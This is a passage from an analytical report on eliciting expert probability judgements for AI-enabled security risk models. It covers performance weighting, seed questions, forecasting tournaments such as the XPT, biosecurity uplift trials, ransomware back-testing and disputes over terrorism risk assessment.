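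It is less clear that the weights from Cooke's classical model are the right remedy. Earlier tests compared the weighted and equal-weight combinations on the same seed questions used to set the weights. The weighted combination won in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that success was also measured by the product of calibration and information, which may have automatically favoured the classical model.

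A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the seed questions and score the result on the others. Colson and Cooke did this for the 33 newer studies, using every possible split of the questions into 80% for setting weights and 20% for testing. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if there were no real difference. Its score was typically 1.4 times that of equal weighting on the test questions, down from 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights.

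All of that advantage came from narrower ranges. On new questions, the weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones, but their calibration scores were about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke consider this loss small, because calibration scores within a single panel often differ by factors of thousands. The trade is good for many purposes but less attractive for rare security events, where a range that is too narrow may exclude the catastrophe the model was built to assess.

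Critics have found weaker results. Robert Clemen, who first questioned how performance weighting does on new questions, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weighting did better in nine of the 14 studies he tested, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later applied the same test to larger sets and found a significant advantage for performance weighting with 28 studies, but no significant difference with 40.

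Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, because the weights always shift towards whoever judged the removed question badly. Suppose one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail gives the expert who favours heads four times the other's weight, which lowers the combined forecast for tails to 32%. The method then has to predict the removed tail.

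This argument shows that the bias exists, but its example uses two experts who are both badly wrong, so it doesn't show how large the bias is in a real panel. Cooke also has a stake in the answer as the method's main developer. On the other side, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites three studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. The question is still open, but the weights probably help a little on average and hurt in some panels. In one of the 33 studies, the weighted combination scored less than half as well as equal weighting on new questions.

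The cut-off may be part of the problem. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts, some well calibrated and some not, and tested the combinations on new questions. Weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, almost all the weight went to one or two experts, and most of the gain disappeared. These results depend on the kinds of experts simulated, but they are plausible because a panel that relies on one or two people loses the benefit of averaging.

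### Seed questions with related answers

The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent, and often they are not. Suppose a panel estimates the number of attacks in eight regions in the same year, and the year is unusually violent everywhere. Most of the true answers will land above the experts' median estimates, and even a well-calibrated expert will appear to have made several mistakes instead of one. In Calleo's simulations with strongly related questions, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts got a standard calibration score below 0.05, when only 5% should have.

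The organisers can correct for this by working out how many independent questions would carry as much information as the set. If ten related questions carry only as much information as five independent ones, they halve the statistic. The expert with hits of 3, 2, 2 and 3 would then score 0.06 instead of 0.002 and would no longer fall below 0.05. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, the set never carries more information than about 15 independent questions, however many are added.

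Two of the panels that Calleo reanalysed dealt with security. One asked 21 seed questions about political violence, such as the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight regions in 2016, and the other asked 18 similar questions about terrorism and conflict. Of the 23 experts who answered every question, only one had a standard calibration score above 0.05. In the first panel, every expert scored below 0.001, and the classical model gave 98% of the weight to one of them. That expert's score rose to 0.047 after the correction, which counted the 21 questions as about 11 independent ones, but the panel as a whole still looked poorly calibrated.

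These results should worry anyone who relies on security experts, because the experts' ranges missed the true counts far too often, even though the events had already happened. The results also show that weighting a weak panel is risky, because the classical model still has to assign the weight to someone when everyone does badly, and the best of a poor group can supply nearly the whole estimate.

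### Seed questions for AI-enabled attacks

SaferAI did not weight its experts by performance. Murray and colleagues used the panel's calibration exercises only as preparation. Halstead and Righetti took track records into account by surveying superforecasters. Colson and Cooke describe selecting superforecasters as an extreme form of performance weighting, since it effectively gives no weight to 98% of the tournament's participants. But tournament questions are about current events, so a good record shows skill with probabilities but doesn't show that a forecaster knows how criminals use AI.

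A useful seed question for an AI risk model would test the same kind of judgement as the model's real questions and have a numerical answer that the experts can't look up but the organisers will learn within months. Seed questions about the ransomware baseline could cover next quarter's count of publicly known victims, the year's total ransom payments, or the share of cases in which attackers stole data. Security companies could also supply unpublished figures, such as how often customers stopped an attack at a particular step.

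Uplift is harder to test. The closest match would be a controlled study of people working with and without AI. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions of such studies' results in advance, as a check on their risk models. Organisers could use the same studies to score each expert by asking for a range before the results come out. This would address the disagreement in SaferAI's first workshop about what a benchmark score means. However, organisers would need results from ten or more of these expensive studies to learn much about any expert's accuracy.

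Threat intelligence, the data that security companies collect on real attacks, is cheaper. Murray and colleagues warn that it is hard to test a risk model against this data, because AI systems and attack numbers change at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of a trend AI has caused. Seed questions avoid part of this difficulty because an expert only has to predict attack numbers, not explain them. A good score therefore would not prove that the expert understands AI's contribution.

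The organisers would also have to change the format slightly, because SaferAI's four questions do not ask for the 5%, 50% and 95% values that the classical model needs. The modellers can convert the range to 90% confidence, but the best guess represents the most likely value, which can differ from the 50% value, so they would have to ask for the 50% value separately. Ten seed questions would add 30 numbers to the 200 that each ransomware expert already gives in a round.

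The organisers should choose questions that don't all depend on the same trend. Forecasts on ten questions about ransomware in 2026 could all be wrong if the police broke up one large gang. A set that mixes kinds of crime, years and measurements would be more informative, and recording these features for each question would let the organisers estimate how much the answers overlap.

Even good seed questions would mostly test experts on common events, because only common events supply enough answers. Modellers of sabotage at a power company could therefore collect seed answers from their panel, calculate the total with both equal weights and performance weights, and publish both totals alongside each expert's score. Colson and Cooke suggest that modellers have reason to use equal weights if performance weighting does better only on the questions that set the weights, and not on questions held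 back.

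## How well experts judge small probabilities

A model of a rare security event may depend on a probability below 1%, where errors are easy to miss. If an expert answers 1% when the right figure is 0.1%, the error is less than one percentage point, but the expected harm comes out ten times too high. By comparison, answering 60% when the right figure is 50% is an error of ten percentage points but makes the expected harm only a fifth too high.

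Much of the evidence on how well experts judge small probabilities comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, including its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

### Rounding, neglect and overstatement

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it could not happen, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. An expert panel is always asked to think about the event, so overestimation is probably the bigger danger. Similarly, in experiments on causes of death, where researchers know the true frequencies, people tend to overestimate rare causes such as botulism and underestimate common ones such as stroke.

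Rounding causes further errors. Suppose every expert on a panel believes an attack has a 0.1% probability, but they all answer in whole percentages. If half write 0% and half write 1%, the arithmetic mean is 0.5%, five times what they believe. If they all write 0%, the attack has zero probability in the model.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) found that rounding forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament to coarse categories, like the verbal ones intelligence analysts use, consistently made them less accurate. That is a good reason to ask experts for numbers, but tournaments barely reward precision near zero, so a forecaster can build an excellent record without learning to tell 1% from 0.1%. Tournaments usually score forecasts by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the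 true chance is 0.1%, answering 1% worsens the expected score by 0.000081. Answering 60% when the true chance is 50% worsens it by 0.01, more than 120 times as much.

Replying to critics of superforecasting, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) say that the research programme set out to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, which required questions that resolved quickly, and that it never aimed to estimate the chances of extreme events. Risk modellers who ask superforecasters about a catastrophe are using them outside the conditions in which they showed their skill.

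### Percentages, odds and comparisons

The format in which people give a probability can greatly change their estimate. In a survey of the general public that accompanied the XPT, one version asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. Another asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of very unlikely events. Its median answer was below 1 in 10 million, about a million times lower.

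The two versions differed in format and examples, so we cannot tell from the survey which caused the drop. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader argued that the format mattered because people see percentages in settings such as elections and odds in settings such as lotteries. Another expected the examples to have the larger effect. Researchers could separate the two effects with four versions, pairing each format once with rare examples and once with common ones.

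An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on extinction and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but a reader replied that an effect much smaller than a factor of a million could still be a factor of a thousand. The first reason also applies less to risk modelling. Few cybersecurity specialists have a settled view on the chance that a given attack step succeeds with the help of a given AI system, so the format has more room to influence them.

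Morris suggests asking for comparisons instead. The organisers name a risk of known size, such as being struck by lightning, and ask whether the security event is more or less likely. Experts then don't have to think in decimals, but the comparison can anchor their answers. Organisers could measure this effect by starting half the panel from a rare event and half from a common one.

A commenter on Morris's article proposed two further methods. Experts could first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. Organisers could also show experts what their answers imply. For example, a 1% yearly chance of sabotage at each of ten similar power companies implies about one such attack every ten years across the group. The expert might accept that or lower the estimate, and modellers would learn more from either response than from the original 1%.

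### What the tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who made estimates, exchanged arguments and could earn money for persuading others. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

The two groups disagreed most about AI. The table shows the median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by each date.

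| By the year | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The gap between the groups is widest for 2100 in percentage points, but the ratio between their answers is largest for 2030, where the probabilities are smallest. The ratio matters more for a risk model because the model multiplies its parameters. Answers also varied within the groups. The AI experts' answers for 2030 spread over roughly ten orders of magnitude, so few of them were close to the median of 0.02%.

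Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, but in SaferAI's workshop, five minutes of discussion could make a group's answers converge. Discussion probably helps less when people disagree about how dangerous the world is. The XPT results suggest such a disagreement, because participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks.

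If estimates reflect a general outlook, they depend heavily on who takes part. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worked on extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat a formula that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. One reason is that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, so a formula that always predicts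 no change scores well on them even though it contains no information about the risk. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

Forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their long-run views on risk, so the resolved questions cannot show whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate for 2100.

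### Biological risk

In its 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about a more specific event, a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the probability at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The generalists' results were similar.

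Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' conditional estimate should then have replaced their baseline, raising their risk estimate fivefold.

A later survey suggests this did not happen. In the second half of 2025, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a median of 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline, even though AI had already met the condition and the new definition was slightly broader. The two panels had different members, which may partly explain the unchanged median. People may also react more strongly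 to a capability when a question describes it as a scenario than when AI gains it without much notice. If so, SaferAI's uplift estimates may also be too high, because they too ask experts to imagine a capability.

The middle half of the answers in the later survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that the median alone does not show. If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the expected annual harm would be $50 million at the bottom of that range and $10 billion at the top.

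### Cyber risk and AI harm in 2026

Halstead and Righetti's survey on computer worms is the closest of these studies to the problem of AI-enabled sabotage, but it is a small pilot. They ran it in 2025, before Anthropic developed Mythos, which the company then voluntarily withheld.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers new questions at regular intervals. The median expert forecast that victims will report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. The median probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

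The panel also estimated the chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, and a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 if it happens at all. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, produced much higher numbers. It asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk and defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For 18 of the risks, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of such harm within five years if current trends continue. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. They are surely not independent, which lowers the figure, but 85% is still far above 16%, although the panel's definition of catastrophe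 was easier to meet.

Wording probably explains part of the gap. The Delphi study's list includes inequality and unemployment, where losses could pass $100 billion gradually rather than in a single event. The experts also judged many risks side by side, and an expert who considers 10% a cautious answer to each question may not notice what those answers imply together. Asking them for an overall probability too would have exposed this.

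### Domain experts and generalist forecasters

Parry and colleagues' survey directly tested the two kinds of forecaster. Before anyone knew the results, participants predicted the outcome of a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025.

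| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew most about laboratory work and made the worst forecasts. They may have found it hard to imagine how beginners struggle with tasks that virologists do routinely. However, the differences between groups were not statistically significant, with so few forecasters in each.

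Experts did better than superforecasters on some XPT questions about AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI actually made on four mathematics and language benchmarks, while experts gave 24.6%. For AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts gave 8.6%.

Superforecasters' tendency to expect less change could explain both results. It helped them when AI turned out to be less useful to novices than people thought, and hurt them when AI progressed faster than people thought. On questions about rare disasters, expecting little change will nearly always look like skill because most years pass without a disaster. In those years, a forecaster who says 0.1% will score better than one who says 1%, even if 1% is correct.

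Jackson and colleagues leave open whether superforecasters can judge how much a given AI capability helps with a given step of a cyberattack. Their workshop participants thought useful estimates require deep knowledge of both the field and AI. For a parameter that resembles past statistics, such as how many firms pay a ransom, generalist forecasters may well be the better choice. For a technical step that no one has seen AI attempt, a modeller should probably collect estimates from both generalists and specialists and publish them separately, because an average would hide how much the two groups disagree.

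### Why outcomes settle so little

Suppose an expert claims that an event has a 1% chance of happening each year. If the claim is right, the probability of *n* years without an event is 0.99ⁿ. By the usual 5% standard, the claim looks wrong after 299 years without an event, when this probability first falls below 0.05.

| Claimed yearly probability | Years without an event before the claim looks wrong |
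|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1.5% | 199 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The rows for 0.3% and 1.5% correspond to the biological study's two estimates. Even 299 years of observation might not be enough to show that an estimate of 1% is wrong. If the true annual probability is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance of at least one event in that time, which would make the 1% estimate look reasonable.

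Underestimates are somewhat easier to catch. If an expert puts the probability of an event at 0.1% a year and it happens within 51 years, the estimate looks wrong at the 5% level. But if the true probability is 1% a year, the event has only a 40% chance of happening in that time, and waiting for a disaster to check the model defeats the model's purpose.

Modellers could try to gather observations faster by counting many countries or companies at once. Thirty countries observed for ten years give 300 country-years, but these are not independent, because the same attackers, software and political crises affect many countries. If outcomes in the same year had a correlation of just 0.1 between countries, the 300 country-years would provide about as much information as 77 independent ones. The probability also changes as AI improves, so the absence of an event in 2020 is weak evidence about the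 probability in 2027.

The outcome of a single forecasting question is even weaker evidence of whether a small probability was accurate. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), written by users dschwarz and will_aldred for the forecasting site Metaculus, concerned a disaster widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it about a 1% chance, and it did not happen. Someone who had thought 1% and 0.1% equally likely to be the right figure should then lower the weight on 1% only from 50% to 49.8%.

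### Precursors and near misses

Counting smaller events that resemble the first part of the disaster is one way to learn more quickly. Suppose 20 intrusions a year reach power companies' office networks and four of them go on to reach the control systems. If each of those four has a 1% chance of causing a major blackout, the yearly risk is about 4%, compared with 0.4% if the chance is 0.1%.

The precursors give good estimates for the early steps but not for the last one. Three years of records would contain 12 serious intrusions and probably no major blackout under either assumption. The expert still has to estimate the last step, which is the most uncertain, though the question is narrower. Jackson and colleagues add that near misses in AI risk are poorly documented, so even the early steps may lack good counts.

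Extrapolating from small attacks to large ones raises a similar problem. Matthew van der Merwe's July 2026 report on the American power grid, which GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises, defines a catastrophic attack as a blackout of around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Suppose an attack of the largest recorded size happens once a decade. If each tenfold increase in size makes an attack three times rarer, the catastrophe happens about once in 810 years, but if it makes an attack ten times rarer, the figure is once in 100,000 years. There are too few recorded attacks to tell which is closer to the truth.

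### Short-run proxy questions

A proxy question resolves soon and bears on a risk that will take much longer to resolve. It is useful only if people who disagree about the long-run risk also disagree about the short-run answer. If pessimists give an outcome a 30% chance and optimists give it 25%, someone who thought both groups equally likely to be right should be 55% confident in the pessimists after seeing it happen. If the two groups give it 80% and 10%, that figure is 89%.

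The XPT's organisers looked for short-run questions that would help predict existential risks, with limited success. Morris reports that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of these questions but disagreed strongly about the risks themselves. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already described the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies".

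A proxy can also resolve for the wrong reason. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) put that question to 67 forecasters, for critical infrastructure in the G20 countries before 1 July 2026. "No" would have been correct if no such attack took place, but also if one did and nobody publicly established who was behind it or what AI contributed. Questions about capabilities are less ambiguous. The virology test in the 2025 biological study had a definite answer within months, and it showed that the experts had expected the capability too late. It did not test their estimate of how the capability would change the risk.

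### Predictions registered before uplift studies

Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing a risk model's estimates with the results of controlled trials, so that researchers can validate part of a model even when they can't validate all of it. For example, Active Site's trial clearly showed the forecasters' main error, which was that their median forecast of 27% for the AI group was far too high.

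The trial was less informative about whether AI helped at all. The published percentages match 5 successes among 76 people without AI and 4 among 77 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 1.4% to 12.8%, so AI could have nearly doubled the novices' true success rate without the trial detecting it.

Learning the uplift study's result changed the outbreak forecasts only a little. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had forecast the study most accurately gave a median of 0.18% before they saw its result, but they still disagreed widely about the outbreak, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.01% to 0.725%.

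Participants also forecast the risk of an outbreak if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Their median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If the whole risk scaled with novices' success rate, it would have risen to 1.5%. The lower forecast is reasonable because the definition of an outbreak also covered accidental releases, which AI help for novices might not affect. The forecasts are consistent with about a third of the baseline risk (0.1 of the 0.3 percentage points) scaling with novices' success rate and the rest staying fixed. Modellers could ask experts for that share directly.

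### Back-testing

In back-testing, modellers apply a model to past years and compare its results with what happened. Insurers can check flood models this way because they have long flood records. SaferAI did a crude version of this check when it compared its ransomware model with actual ransom payments.

Jackson and colleagues warn that back-testing is hard even when the data exist, because sources report damage so differently. Public databases of software flaws also typically do not record AI's contribution, so a risk model's total can look right even when its estimate of AI uplift is wrong. If a risk model reproduces yearly ransomware losses, which come from frequent attacks, that is little evidence that it can accurately estimate the risk of an attack that has never happened.

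In the XPT, simple formulas matched or beat individual forecasters. This suggests that modellers should also compare a risk model's back-test with a simple extension of the previous trend. If the model does no better, its detailed structure is not yet a reason for extra confidence, though it may still help people decide which defences to strengthen.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis tests how much the result changes when the inputs change. In a model that only multiplies, changing any input by the same percentage has the same effect on the result, so modellers have to vary each parameter across its plausible range to see which ones matter most. A step whose probability could be anywhere from 50% to 90% can change the total by a factor of 1.8, while one that could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1% can change it by a factor of ten, so the second deserves the experts' time.

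Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the ranking of the most important parameters stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. They consider it a good sign when different models identify the same defence as most effective, even if their estimates of total damage differ. These checks take little effort and are worth doing, but they will not detect a bias that all the experts share.

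The analysis is most helpful when it starts from a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and halves the chance of an attack that would cause $1 billion of harm. The safeguard pays for itself if the yearly chance of the attack without it is above 0.4%. Experts then only have to judge whether the probability is above or below 0.4%, the kind of comparison Morris recommends. If nearly all of them agree on that, their disagreement over the exact value doesn't matter for the decision.

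### Ransomware in 2026 as a live test

SaferAI's models include estimates for "saturation", the point at which AI reliably solves every task in Cybench and BountyBench. Murray and colleagues report that total risk at that point is significantly higher than with the best systems available when they ran their study in 2025. If that is right, losses should rise as criminals start using such systems, a prediction that real events can test fairly soon.

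AI may saturate Cybench, a hacking benchmark, sooner than many people expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters underestimated the year's progress on it. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

A benchmark score does not measure who can use the system, however. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models. Restrictions like this, and the time criminals need to change their methods, could delay any effect on attacks.

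The available data on losses are too broad to isolate ransomware. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, about 27% a year. At that rate, they would reach about $27 billion in 2026. The institute's expert panel forecast $25 billion for 2026 with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. A total near $27 billion would fit the slow scenario slightly better but would hardly rule out the rapid one.

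Ransomware makes up a small part of such totals. Even if victims reported every dollar of ransom to the FBI, doubling the estimated $813 million paid worldwide in 2024 would add only about 4% to the 2025 total, far less than the total's usual yearly growth. Ransomware payments could therefore double while the FBI's total stayed on trend, and the total could rise steeply because of fraud alone, which many of the panel's respondents expected to be a main driver of future losses.

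Victim counts would provide a better test. SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms implies 128 successful attacks a year (10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4%). If AI doubled the number of attempts, there would be 256. Chance alone would typically move a count of 128 by about 11, so a doubling should stand out. But the modellers put the number of groups between 1 and 40, and 20 groups without any help from AI would also produce 256 successes. A single year's count therefore cannot isolate AI's effect. The change from one year to the next is more informative, provided the source counts victims the same way each year and the police have not just broken up a large gang.

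SaferAI could make the test much stronger by choosing one source of victim counts and publishing two forecasts for the coming year, one with AI uplift and one without. It would also need to state in advance what share of criminal groups it expects to have access to AI at the saturation level. Otherwise, if the count stayed flat, the modellers could always say that the criminals did not yet have the tools, even if the uplift estimate was too high.

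## Estimating the probability that someone will choose to attack

An attacker may read a published estimate of the risk of attack, or notice guards hired because of it, and choose another target. By contrast, publishing an estimate of when a nuclear reactor's pipe will crack does not make it crack sooner. Two parameters in a risk model, the number of attackers and the number of attempts, depend on attackers' decisions, and many potential attackers have not yet decided. Terrorism analysts have argued for two decades about whether experts can give a meaningful probability for this kind of choice, and most of their arguments also apply to AI risk models.

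### What 85 experts answered

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chair of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports the 85 replies. The experts estimated, as a percentage, the probability of each kind of attack happening somewhere in the world.

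| Attack within ten years | Median | Mean | Extreme answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 20% | 29.2% | One expert at 0%, four at 100% |
| Major biological attack | 20% | 32.6% | Three below 4%, four at 97% or more |
| Major chemical attack | 15% | 30.5% | Three at 0%, three at 100% |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 40% | 39.8% | Nine at 3% or less, nine at 80% or more |

Lugar warns that compounding the four answers does not give the chance of at least one such attack, because the risks are not independent. But he puts that chance as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten, close to the 48% and 67% that result from compounding the medians as if the risks were independent. If the risks were strongly linked, the ten-year figure could be as low as 40%, the median for a dirty bomb alone.

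No nuclear attack followed in the next ten years. The four experts who answered 100% were therefore wrong, but this is weak evidence about the others, since there was an 80% chance of no attack if the median was right. The five-year estimates could also have been right without a catastrophe, because even a combined risk of 50% leaves an even chance that nothing happens. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested otherwise after four years without a catastrophe, saying that 2010 would have to be a terrible year for those estimates to hold up.

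*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects other writers' comments on the Lugar survey. Edieal Pinker noted that 62% of the experts put the nuclear risk between 10% and 50%, and that the top of this range would justify five times as much defensive spending as the bottom. Pinker also presented the average estimate as the chance of an attack on the United States, although the question covered the whole world. Carl Bialik of the *Wall Street Journal* suspected that arms experts overstate risk because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. Lugar had invited people whose opinions he valued, and none of them thought their country was spending too much on preventing the spread of weapons.

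A better procedure would have removed some of these faults. The experts gave single percentages without discussing them, so the estimates may differ partly because the experts interpreted the question differently. But even a facilitated panel would have had to guess what a terrorist group would decide to do.

### The bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a Bioterrorism Risk Assessment that ranked 28 disease agents by the risk of terrorists using them. According to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), dozens of biological weapons experts gave probabilities for the stages of an event tree, including the terrorists' choices of target and agent. The analysts multiplied the probabilities along each branch and combined the results with simulated casualties.

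DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In 2008 the council's committee concluded that the probability of an adversary choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In its view, experts can supply facts about resources and technology, and the model should then work out which attack best serves the attacker's goals. An expert who estimates the probability directly has to consider all those facts at once, which the committee called daunting. The committee advised against basing any decision on the assessment until DHS had corrected this and other faults.

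Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the committee, illustrate the problem with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center and to their choosing airliners as weapons. Multiplying these together and then by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

This example is less convincing than it looks, because splitting a threat into many scenarios makes the risk from each one small without reducing the total risk. Suppose experts estimate a 10% chance per year of an attack that kills 3,000 people, spread evenly over 200 combinations of target and method. Each combination then accounts for only 1.5 of the 300 expected deaths per year. The stronger part of the argument is that terrorists look for the combination that suits them best rather than picking one at random, and look again when the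 defences change.

In a technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) replied that its probabilities already allowed for this. The intelligence analysts who supplied them had first discussed the terrorists' objectives and decision-making, and a committee member had accepted at a meeting that an analyst could account for all of this in one number. That is possible, but a reader can't see which objectives the analyst assumed, and nobody can update the number for a new defence without going back to the analyst.

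DHS also reported that a simpler analysis, run in parallel, confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. This is mildly reassuring, though two methods can agree because they share assumptions.

With the review, DHS (2008) published a letter from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who had polled seven specialists. Five agreed that event trees and probabilities are useful for terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about using them alone and wanted to supplement them with other methods. Ezell and von Winterfeldt note that the seven were not necessarily familiar with the DHS assessment, so the poll supports the general approach more than DHS's use of it.

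### Can an estimate defeat itself?

The dispute continued in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Bennett had managed the DHS assessment. Brown and Cox (2011) responded with *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Brown had sat on the committee that criticised the assessment.

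Defenders of such estimates argue that every probability depends on what the person giving it knows. An earthquake expert conditions on present knowledge, and a terrorism expert can likewise condition on present defences, motives and capabilities, then revise the estimate when a new defence is introduced. Ezell and von Winterfeldt add that comparing probabilities is easier than estimating absolute ones. Few people can estimate the probability of a radiological attack in the next ten years, but many would agree that it is more likely than a nuclear one because it is easier to carry out. Comparisons may be enough to rank disease agents, but they cannot show whether a vaccine programme is worth its cost, so the committee wanted at least a rough idea of the absolute size of each risk.

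Brown and Cox reply that an attacker can respond to the estimate itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, where he expects strong defences, and the bottom two, which he thinks will fail. He carries out the third, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker, unsure what would work, picks whatever the experts ranked first, so a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

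Both attackers need to know the ranking, which the defender could keep secret. Brown and Cox give a second example that works even with perfect secrecy. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each attack to 200,000. The attacker only wants to succeed, so he would normally choose B. But if he can find out beforehand whether B will work, he carries out B 60% of the time, with certain success, and falls back on A the other 40%.

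| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker cannot test B | Expected deaths if he can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

An analyst who overlooks the attacker's research puts the whole defence on B. If the attacker can test B, that choice results in 36,000 more expected deaths than splitting the defence.

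A defender of event trees can answer that the tree would give the right result if its inputs were a 60% chance of B, a 40% chance of A, and certain success whenever the attacker chooses B. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, but object that analysts can skip this step when they give only a probability. The disagreement is therefore about whether experts do this reasoning reliably in their heads, which neither paper tests.

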